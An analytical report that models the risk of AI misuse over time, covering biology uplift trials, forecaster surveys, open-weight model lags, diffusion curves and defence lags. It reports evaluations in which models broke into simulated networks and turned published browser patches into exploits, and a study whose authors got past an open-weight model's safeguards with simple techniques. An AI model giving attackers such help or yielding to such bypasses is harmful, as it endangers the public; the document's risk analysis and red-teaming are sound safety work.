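This figure is convenient for an illustration but too fragile to use as a real estimate. The 0.10 is a small difference between two medians, and no individual expert may have expected a 90% reduction. If the median with safeguards were 0.5% instead of 0.4%, the calculated effectiveness would be 79%, and the residual hazard in the running example would be about 0.25 points instead of 0.12. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards do not change the baseline. If DNA screening lowered the baseline to 0.2%, then 0.2 points of the remaining 0.4% would come from AI, and effectiveness would again be 79%.

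The running example also applies the percentage from the influenza scenario to the troubleshooting scenario, though the same safeguards might work less well against a different kind of help. The experts were judging a world in which the most capable models are all proprietary, so their answers cannot show how well DNA screening alone would work if people could already download an equally capable open-weight model.

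### Putting beginners in a laboratory

Trials can test whether AI gives beginners the practical skills that these scenarios assume. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and worked in an equipped laboratory. They were randomly assigned to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76). The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants received objectives but no instructions on how to reach them, and their only laboratory training was in safety. Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

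Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Because only nine people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut a beginner's chances to a quarter or more than doubled them, but a fivefold improvement is hard to reconcile with the result.

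After the trial, Hong and colleagues decided to pool data from five tasks to look for smaller effects. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, and more of them grew human cells (69% against 55%), although chance could explain that gap. With more time, this partial progress might have become finished work, since Righetti's figures suggest that most people who succeed persist for much longer than eight weeks.

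AI helps beginners much more in computer tasks than in laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested hands-on work by Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory, but it was a small pilot. An analyst who used the fourfold gain to model laboratory success would ignore the steps at which most of Active Site's participants failed.

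Ratios like these also depend heavily on how well people do without AI. Anthropic tested whether its Claude Opus 4 model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and measured a 2.53-fold gain against a risk threshold of fivefold. *AI and Biological Risk* points out that the group without AI scored 25%, so reaching the threshold would have required a score of 125%. Unless the scale went above 100%, nobody could have reached it. The absolute change is more useful for estimating a hazard rate. Increases from 1% to 5% and from 5% to 25% are both fivefold, but in a group of a million people the first adds 40,000 capable people and the second adds 200,000.

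### How forecasters responded to the trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed the panel of 77 mentioned earlier for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict this trial's results before they were known. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%.

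The panel's median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as in the 2025 study, but its members disagreed widely. A quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter at or above 1%. If the yearly rate stayed constant, those two figures would give ten-year risks of 0.05% and 9.5%.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The group's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a modest revision given that they had expected AI to more than double the success rate. A forecaster could reasonably make only a small change, though, because the trial tested models from mid-2025 and the question was about 2028.

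Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how they would estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave a different result. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate was 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%. The forecasters did not expect such results soon. Their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

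A fivefold gain in skill only roughly doubles the risk, perhaps partly because "human-caused" outbreaks include accidents, such as a leak from a research laboratory, and better-trained beginners would do little to change the rate of those. If half of the 0.3% comes from accidents and stays the same, a rise in the total to 0.7% would take the risk of a deliberate outbreak from 0.15% to 0.55%, nearly fourfold. Attacks by states and skilled groups would also dilute the effect, because these actors gain less from help aimed at beginners. The even split is invented, since the survey did not collect one, but an analyst who wants the risk of terrorism alone has to make some such split before using the forecasts.

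### Evidence from late 2026

The models in the Active Site trial are now well out of date, and part of their failure seems to have come from mistakes that newer models avoid. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One core task began with a design problem that participants could solve on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got past this step, but the notebooks show that only 29 used a workable design in their final attempt, and the models had often given wrong advice. Because only 12 of the 56 completed the task, the original count had made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle.

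The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable design and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is probably too optimistic, because people who found a workable design despite bad advice may also have been better at the rest. The calculation also covers only one of the three tasks. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential errors and handle badly written questions better. The forecasters lowered their figure from 0.3% to 0.2% because of a result that might not hold for current models, so 0.2% is a doubtful choice for a new estimate. Using 0.7% would require an actual trial that showed fivefold uplift.

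*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more broadly against relying on beginners' lack of practical know-how for protection. Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors, who have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, think the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial is some evidence against the strong form of this claim, since more than nine in ten participants failed to finish the core tasks even with materials and equipment provided. But participants had only eight weeks, and an attacker could take longer.

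Analysts can now put these questions to AI models as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading models. The models also make forecasts conditional on AI progress. When each model assumed an AI capability score at the 75th percentile of its own predictions for six months ahead, its probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This increase is not comparable to the experts' fivefold increase for the virology test, because the experts' condition concerned a specific biological skill and the event they forecast was a much smaller disaster.

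AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. This limits their use here, because the added hazard is the difference between two forecasts made under different conditions. Once 2028 is over, people can score only the forecast whose condition occurred, so they can't check the difference directly.

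### One year and one definition

Participants in both human surveys were asked only about 2028. Using their answers for a decade means assuming that the 2028 rate holds in every year, which they never said. The table shows the results under that assumption.

| Forecast for 2028 | Yearly probability | Ten-year risk if the rate never changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, experts, no condition | 0.3% | 3.0% |
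| The same experts, AI matches top virology team | 1.5% | 13.9% |
| The same experts, half of non-experts can make influenza virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same scenario with both safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| Trial survey, after the result | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Trial survey, if a later trial found fivefold uplift | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The AI forecasts show that the risk in a single year can be a misleading guide to later years. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's four models gave a median probability of 0.01% that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity within twelve months, and 0.47% by the end of 2030. The remaining 0.46 percentage points are spread over about 3.3 years, or roughly 0.14% a year, which is fourteen times the rate for the first twelve months. Extending the first-year rate to 2030 would therefore miss nearly all of the forecast risk.

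The threshold also matters. The trial survey counted an outbreak if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and *AI and Biological Risk* gives nearly the same pair of thresholds for the 2025 study. The running example uses only the death threshold, so its event is slightly narrower than the one the experts may have had in mind. In one of its thresholds, the AI dashboard pairs 100,000 deaths with a much lower damage figure, $220 billion.

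A broader definition can raise the estimate a lot. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about AI risks between 2025 and 2030. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), they gave a 21% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons, cyberattacks and other mass harm if organisations stayed on their current course. If that risk is spread evenly over five years, the hazard rate is 4.7% a year. This is about three times the running example's highest rate, even though the death threshold is one million, ten times higher than the example's. The survey's definition also includes losses above $100 billion and "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count. Using 4.7% in the running example would give a ten-year risk of 38%, but this would be the risk of the event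 defined in the survey, not the one defined in the example.

### Expected deaths from open-weight models

Some estimates give expected deaths without using a threshold. In 2025, one AI safety researcher estimated that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause roughly 100,000 expected deaths a year, about eight times the 12,000 added in Righetti's model. The researcher assumed that such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, with about 30 million deaths, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. Righetti's AI scenario adds more, about 0.9 points, but for epidemics that are usually much smaller. An extra 0.1 points would account for 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the total of 100,000 requires a larger increase or some weight on even deadlier pandemics.

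The 100,000 deaths also have a different baseline, since they are the difference between releasing such models openly and keeping them closed behind good safeguards. The nearest equivalent in the running example is the part of the added hazard that the defence removes, 1.08 percentage points a year. With Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is 27,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the average epidemic would have to kill about 9.3 million people. Someone who expects epidemics that deadly could therefore accept both the example's rates and the higher death toll.

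Righetti's 12,000 may be lower partly because it is the difference between two medians from a simulation, while expected deaths are an average, which a small chance of an enormous pandemic can raise greatly. The higher estimate also depends on the attempt rate, the weakest input in Righetti's model.

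## Modelling how quickly the capability spreads

The experts who supplied the running example's figure of 1.5% a year did not say how long potential attackers would take to get the new AI capability and learn to use it. Until attackers have done both, only part of the added hazard applies. An analyst has to choose the access curve's shape, midpoint and steepness, but in most cases nearly all of the curve's effect on cumulative risk comes from the midpoint.

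### Four shapes for the access curve

A jump, the sudden step used in the running example, has only one parameter, its date m. It suits the release of an open-weight model if everyone who wants to misuse the model can do so on the day it appears.

A straight ramp needs a start date s and a length R. Between s and s + R,

access(t) = (t − s) / R

with 0 before the ramp and 1 after it. The midpoint is s + R/2. Nothing in nature spreads in a perfectly straight line, but both parameters are easy to explain and to argue about.

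The logistic curve is the familiar S shape:

access(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here m is again the midpoint, and k is the steepness. The climb from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/k years, so it takes about four years when k is 1.1 per year. Access grows at the rate k × access × (1 − access). Growth is slow at first because few people have the capability and can pass it on, and slow at the end because few people still lack it.

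Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published the fourth curve in 1969 to forecast sales of household durables. It separates people who take something up on their own from people who copy others. Among those who still lack the capability, the share gaining it per year is p + q × access, where p is the rate of independent adoption and q is the strength of imitation. Starting from zero access at date 0, this gives

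access(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

With p = 0.1 and q = 1, people without the capability gain it at a rate of 10% a year at first and 60% a year once half of the final group has it, which takes 2.3 years. For misuse, q might represent instructions passed around a forum, or a widely reported attack that gives other people the idea.

The added hazard should reflect how many people eventually gain the capability, which is a separate question from the shape of the curve. Early data are seldom enough to estimate that number, because the lower part of a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth. A curve that levels off at a thousand people and one that levels off at a million can fit the same first few observations.

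### Why the midpoint matters more than the steepness

With no defences, the cumulative hazard over a window of T years is the baseline hazard times T, plus the added hazard times the area under the access curve. If access jumps at date m, that area is T − m, the number of years left after the jump.

Now replace the jump with a gradual curve that is symmetric about the same midpoint. Some people gain access before m, which adds area that the jump did not have. Others gain it only after m, which removes area. On a symmetric curve, access one year before the midpoint is exactly as far above 0 as access one year after it is below 1, and the same is true at two years, or at any other distance. The gain and the loss cancel. As long as the whole rise fits inside the window, the area is still T − m and

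cumulative hazard = baseline × T + added × (T − m)

The result does not depend on the steepness. In the running example, with the midpoint at year 5 of a ten-year window, the cumulative hazard is 0.003 × 10 + 0.012 × 5 = 0.09, and the cumulative risk is 8.6%. The risk is the same whether the capability spreads in a jump at year 5, a ramp from year 4 to year 6, or a ramp over the whole decade.

The logistic curve never quite reaches 0 or 1, so the result is only a close approximation for it. A five-year ramp that starts immediately has its midpoint at 2.5 years, takes four years to climb from 10% to 90%, and gives a ten-year risk of 11.3%. A logistic curve with the same midpoint and four-year climb gives 11.2%, because a little of its early rise falls before the ten-year window starts.

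People often describe diffusion as fast or slow without fixing its midpoint, and in that case speed does change the risk. The table shows ramps that all start at the beginning of the window, without defences.

| Length of ramp | Midpoint | Risk over 5 years | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 6.1% | 12.9% | 30.4% |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 4.4% | 11.3% | 29.2% |
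| 10 years | 5 years | 3.0% | 8.6% | 27.0% |

A slower ramp lowers the risk because its midpoint comes later. Over five years, the two-year ramp carries about twice the risk of the ten-year ramp. Over 25 years it carries only about an eighth more, since by then both have spent most of the window at full access. Whether a capability takes two years or ten to spread is therefore important for a five-year estimate but makes little proportional difference to a 25-year one. In absolute terms, though, the two-year ramp adds 0.033 to the cumulative hazard over five years, compared with the ten-year ramp, and 0.048 over either of the longer windows.

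The bottom left figure also shows that the midpoint formula fails when the window ends before the rise is complete. A ten-year ramp is only half finished after five years. Its midpoint is the last day of the five-year window, so the formula would count no years of access, whereas the true area is 1.25 years' worth. Steepness also matters again in this case. With a midpoint at year 5 and a five-year window, the risk is the baseline 1.5% for a jump, 1.8% for a ramp from year 4 to year 6, and 3.0% for the ten-year ramp. The risk is higher for slower rises because some people get the capability before the midpoint.

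The result extends to lopsided curves if we use the average date of access instead of the midpoint, because each potential attacker adds to the hazard only for the part of the window that remains after they gain access. The two dates coincide on a symmetric curve but usually differ on a Bass curve. With p = 0.1 and q = 1 the difference is small, with an average of 2.4 years and a midpoint of 2.3. The difference is larger when nobody imitates anybody. With q = 0 and p = 0.2, half of the final group has access after 3.5 years, but the average is 5 years because some attackers gain access much later. Using the midpoint in that case would give a 25-year risk of 28.4% instead of 27.1%. That error is tolerable given the uncertainty in the added hazard, which suggests that an analyst with limited time should spend very little of it choosing between a ramp and an S curve.

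### Having the model, using it and trying

"Access" can mean that a person can obtain a model with the dangerous skill, can use it to attack successfully, or has begun to consider an attack. Modellers often treat these as one event and tend to tie the whole access curve to the model's release, because only the release has a public date.

If the delays follow one another, the average date of access is the sum of the average delays. Suppose that a sufficiently capable open-weight model appears after six months, that the average eventual attacker needs another 18 months to learn to use it successfully, and that they take a further year to think of using it. The average date of access is then three years. The ten-year risk in the running example is 10.8%, compared with 13.4% if the modeller counts only the delay before release. If all the delays end within five years, the five-year risk is 3.8%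 instead of 6.7%. These delays are invented, but any attack that takes practice must involve some delay of this kind.

People who never learn, or never try, lower the curve's final level rather than delay it. The added hazard should already exclude them, as Righetti's headcount does, so also lowering the access curve for them would count their absence twice.

The gap between having a model and succeeding with it varies with the kind of attack. In biology, a person with the best available model still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, which most beginners in the Active Site trial failed at. In cyber misuse, the model can do much of the work itself. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published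 but not yet delivered to users into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Someone using that model may gain usable skill within days of its becoming available.

Whether people then try to misuse the capability is the hardest part to observe. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that October, which some observers took as the point when cyber risks from AI began to materialise. Newspapers reported that incident responders were under strain. But defenders look for flaws too, so more disclosures need not mean more attempted attacks. Lambert also warns against reading much into thefts from cryptocurrency firms, which suffered large hacks long before these models existed. This is thin evidence about attempts, and it concerns profitable crimes. People with no money to gain may respond to a new capability more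 slowly, or hardly at all.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Availability is the only delay that researchers measure regularly. They measure how long after a closed model's release the best open-weight models match it. A closed model is one that a company runs on its own computers and can restrict or withdraw.

Epoch AI makes the comparison on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its first average, published in October 2025, covers the period since January 2023, and its second covers the first five months of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index limited to cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70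 short tasks and on simulated company networks. The newest figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Measurement | Skills compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 months |
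| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found longer lags. Open models were 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

Reading a trend into the table would probably be a mistake. Epoch AI's figures of three and four months are averages over periods of very different length. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills narrowed from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months, while the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the general gap had been growing since January 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came out. Barry's later figure for cyber uses different tests from AISI's, so comparing the two cannot show whether the narrowing has reversed.

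A short lag can also coexist with a wide gap in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cyber than the strongest closed American models. At the same time, AISI placed it only four to seven months behind the frontier.

### What biases a measured lag

The choice of benchmark is the largest source of error in estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, and Epoch AI lists this as a reason its own estimate of the lag may be too short. The 8–10 months from private benchmarks is probably closer to the truth for unfamiliar problems, and the lag on real tasks may be longer still. Other errors can make the lag look too long. Researchers who want to protect private questions often run open models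 through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a good model look worse than it is. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

The estimated lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI recalculates both models' scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counts the open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. That standard is generous, and the lag rose from four months to six when Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher.

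The lag of the best open model also grows by a day every day until a better one appears, so an estimate made just after a release will look short. In Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December.

Even a lag measured on release day can be wrong for a particular skill. Suppose closed models reach a score of 300 in January and 340 in June, and the best open model jumps from 290 to 340 in August. The open model is two months behind at its release. But if a dangerous skill requires a score of 300, open models gain it seven months after closed models do.

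Companies test their best systems privately before release and hold some back, as both Epoch AI and Raschka point out, so the lag between the most advanced model in existence and the best open one is longer than comparisons of public models show. Those comparisons therefore underestimate how long defenders with early access have to prepare. This bias doesn't affect predictions of when an open model will be released, as long as the analyst counts the lag from the public release date. Suppose a company holds a capability privately for three months before release, and an open model matches it six months after release. Adding six months to the date when the company first had the capability would give a prediction three months too early.

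The lag measurements that researchers argue about most strongly affect the risk over the next year but barely change the risk over the next decade. If the running example uses a single jump, a lag of three months gives a one-year risk of 1.2%, and a lag of ten months gives 0.5%. Over ten years, the same two lags give 13.7% and 13.1%. The slower process of learning and trying matters more over a decade because it can move the midpoint much further.

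### Cost and home computers

Downloadable weights are of limited use to someone who cannot afford to run them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how the cost of training a model to any fixed level of performance falls over time as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. More organisations can then afford that level (the "access effect"), while the biggest spenders can use the same improvements to reach higher performance (the "performance effect"). New capabilities should therefore appear first at a few rich companies and reach everyone else later, with those companies still ahead.

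The cost of running models has also fallen. On short cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. A full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. These figures are calculated from advertised prices, and V4-Pro did noticeably worse than Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks, so it is not a cheaper equivalent for every task. Still, almost anyone can afford tens of dollars for an attempt.

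Running a large open model generally means renting computers, though, and their owner might notice the misuse or keep records. A model that runs on a home computer avoids that risk. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models of a year earlier or less. The finding is now over a year old and concerns general ability, so it may not hold for long, complicated cyber tasks. If it does, a ramp describes availability fairly well, because the capability first appears outside a company's control about six months after the first closed model and reaches home computers after about twelve. The midpoint would then be nine months, which is three months later than a jump at six months and lowers the cumulative hazard in the running example by 0.003.

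### Projecting a date for one cyber skill

People are most tempted to forecast from a lag when a closed model has just done something alarming. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), the network has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

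Adding Barry's lag of 6–7 months to 1 December gives June or early July 2027 as the date when an open-weight model could do the same. But the lag is measured from one model to another, and 1 December is a publication date. GPT-6 Astra was available earlier. By 23 October it already shared the top place in Epoch AI's general index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Counting from that date gives late April or May 2027, and an earlier release date would make the projection earlier still. Adding the 8–10 month lag from private benchmarks to 23 October gives late June to late August 2027.

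These dates are right only if the average lag holds for this skill. It may not, because AISI found that open models were further behind on simulated networks than on short tasks. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lose track during long tasks. The network comparison also used only a small set of networks, and AISI considers it the weaker of its two comparisons.

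The projection also assumes that the lag will stay the same after a sudden advance. AISI based its estimate of 4–7 months on open models that matched the closed frontier of February 2026 or earlier, and warned that this could not predict whether open models would repeat the larger jumps that followed. If the newest closed models depend on expensive or secret methods, the next lag could be longer. The projection also depends on someone publishing the weights. A company that builds such a model could decide to keep it closed, or a government could tell it to, and the projected date would then pass without an open release.

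One earlier case offers a rough check on this lag. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's previous network, The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. With a lag of 6–7 months, an open equivalent would have appeared in October or November. By the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They also got past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and building exploits is only part of taking over a network. Still, the case doesn't support the idea that the lag grows after a big jump in capability.

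If the projected date is right, people will be able to download a model that can defeat Zero Energy by then, but real networks are harder in at least one respect. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. It also notes that the tests ran with safeguards switched off, so they are a poor guide to what customers can do with OpenAI's public service but a good guide to an open-weight model, whose users can remove the safeguards themselves. An analyst could reasonably use the projected date as the start of an access curve for attacks on weakly watched networks, but it would be a mistake to use it as the midpoint for attacks on well-defended ones.

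### When a forecast of rapid spread was wrong

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By the end of 1975, China and India had carried out tests and Israel was widely believed to have weapons. That made seven nuclear powers, and there are nine today.

Kennedy's figures implied between 11 and 16 new nuclear states in twelve years, but only three appeared. The error lay less in the speed of the spread than in its final reach, because the spread stopped well short of fifteen countries rather than getting there a decade late. A lower added hazard can represent this error, but moving the access curve's midpoint cannot, since that changes only the timing. If the running example overstates the final reach to a similar degree, so that only a quarter of the added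 hazard materialises, the ten-year risk with a five-year ramp is 5.1% instead of 11.3%. Keeping the full added hazard and stretching the ramp to ten years lowers the risk only to 8.6%.

But Kennedy was describing what might happen unless efforts to prevent it succeeded. Governments then made those efforts, most visibly in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. When people act on a warning, it will look like a bad forecast afterwards. Citing the nuclear case as a reason to expect slow spread therefore requires identifying who will make similar efforts this time.

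The spread of nuclear weapons also faced physical obstacles that software does not. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large industrial plants and years of work to produce, and inspectors can look for the plants. Even with stolen designs, the second country to build a bomb had to build its own factories, whereas the second user of an open-weight model only needs to copy a file, and the developer cannot take it back. The nuclear record is therefore of little use for estimating availability in cyber misuse. It is more relevant to biology, where someone who has the file still needs materials and laboratory work to make a weapon, although a biology laboratory is far cheaper and more ordinary than an enrichment plant.

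The comparison with nuclear weapons does carry over in one respect, since it suggests that not everyone able to carry out an attack will attempt one. Sweden, West Germany, Japan and several other countries could probably have built nuclear weapons and decided against it. But those were a few dozen governments, with allies to reassure them and a treaty to sign. A model of AI misuse has to cover hundreds of thousands of unidentified individuals, and even if almost all of them held back, some might still attempt an attack.

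## Modelling when defences arrive

The full added hazard applies from when attackers gain a capability until a matching defence is in place. After that, only the residual hazard remains. In the running example, the length of the first period is the defence lag, L, and the defence's effectiveness is e.

### The lag formula

Suppose that attackers have the capability from the first day of a window of T years, and that the defence arrives all at once L years later. The full added hazard applies for the first L years. A share 1 − e of it remains for the other T − L years, so

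cumulative added hazard = added hazard × [L + (1 − e)(T − L)]

Inside the brackets, L is the lag term and (1 − e)(T − L) is the residual term, both measured in years of undefended hazard. With a three-year lag, 90% effectiveness and a ten-year window, the terms are 3 and 0.7, so the decade carries as much added hazard as 3.7 years without defences. Multiplying 3.7 by 1.2% a year and adding the baseline's 0.03 gives a cumulative hazard of 0.0744, which corresponds to a risk of 7.2%.

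| Defence lag | Lag term (years) | Residual term at 90% effectiveness (years) | Ten-year risk at 90% effectiveness | Ten-year risk at 50% effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.9 | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| 3 years | 3 | 0.7 | 7.2% | 10.2% |
| 5 years | 5 | 0.5 | 9.2% | 11.3% |
| No defence within the window | 10 | 0 | 13.9% | 13.9% |

A mediocre defence that arrives early can reduce risk as much as a good one that arrives late. A defence that arrives after one year and removes half of the added hazard leaves the same 9.2% risk as one that arrives after five years and removes 90%.

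The lag term and the residual term are equal when L = (1 − e)(T − L), which rearranges to T = L × (1 + 1/(1 − e)). T is then 11L for a defence that is 90% effective and 3L for one that is 50% effective. With a three-year lag, the residual term overtakes the lag term after 33 years in the first case and after nine years in the second.

Over a decade, most of the added hazard that remains despite a strong defence accumulates before the defence arrives. Raising effectiveness from 90% to 95% helps only as much as having the 90% defence in place about five months sooner. Raising effectiveness from 50% to 60% helps as much as having the 50% defence in place almost a year and a half sooner.

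The formula assumes that access and the defence each arrive in a sudden jump, but gradual changes make little difference as long as L is measured from the midpoint of the rise in access to the midpoint of the defence's spread. If access climbs steadily over the first five years and the defence spreads steadily from year 3 to year 8, the ten-year risk is 6.9%. Jumps at the two midpoints, 2.5 and 5.5 years, also give 6.9%. When the capability arrives partway through the window, as it does here, T is the time left after its arrival.

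### A defence that exists and a defence in use

Analysts can easily make L too short by ending it on the day someone invents, publishes or legislates a defence. Suppose a defence is invented after one year and the people who need it adopt it at an even pace over the next four. They adopt it after three years on average, so the ten-year risk is 7.2%. Ending L at the invention would give 5.1%.

Using the average lag underestimates the risk when attackers switch to unprotected targets. If half of the targets have the defence after one year and the other half after five, the average lag is again three years, and the risk is 7.2% if attackers keep to their original targets. If they all switch to the unprotected half, early adoption does not reduce the total risk until year 5, and the risk is 9.2%.

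In cybersecurity, the late half is fairly easy to identify. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes hospitals, utilities and port authorities as "trailing-edge organizations" that run critical systems, spend too little on security and cannot compete with banks for skilled staff. Obscurity has partly protected them because human attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap AI labour for attackers removes that protection.

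Commercial arrangements can widen the gap between early and late adopters. Saini writes in *Security and Vendor response* that companies selling responses to AI-discovered flaws increasingly pool their findings privately and send repaired software to paying subscribers or vetted members before they tell the public. The companies justify this by saying that an attacker can work backwards from a published fix within hours. That is a real reason for secrecy, but it means non-subscribers have a longer defence lag for the same flaw.

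### The adaptation buffer

Defenders can start work before attackers have a capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this head start an "adaptation buffer". She defines it as the limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, because the most advanced models can already do it but widely available ones cannot.

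If defenders need D years from the first clear warning until the defence is in use, and the buffer lasts B years, then

defence lag = D − B, or zero if B is longer than D

With D at four years and B at one, the lag is three years, as in the table. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: delay the capability becoming widely available, or forecast it sooner, for example through trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. Toner judged that the warning had already come for models that help novices make known pathogens, so work on defences should begin.

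Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, separate measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who gets them from measures that reduce the harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. They call the second kind adaptation, and divide it into three types by where they interrupt the path to harm. Avoidance, such as a credible threat of punishment, makes misuse harder or less attractive to attempt. Defence, such as training staff to recognise fraudulent emails, makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Remedy, such as backup power in a hospital, limits the damage after an attack has succeeded.

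These categories affect different parts of a misuse model. Avoidance mostly lowers the attempt rate, and defence lowers the chance of success. Whether remedy belongs in the hazard rate depends on how the event is defined. In the running example, the event is an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, so a vaccine that arrives in time to keep deaths below that number lowers the cumulative risk. If the event were the release of a virus, the same vaccine would save just as many lives but leave the cumulative risk unchanged.

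Several modest measures can combine to give strong protection. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves their chance of success and remedy halves the chance that an outbreak passes the threshold, then an eighth of the added hazard remains, assuming the measures work independently. That is an effectiveness of 87.5%. The true figure is probably lower, because attackers who are skilled in one respect tend to be skilled in others.

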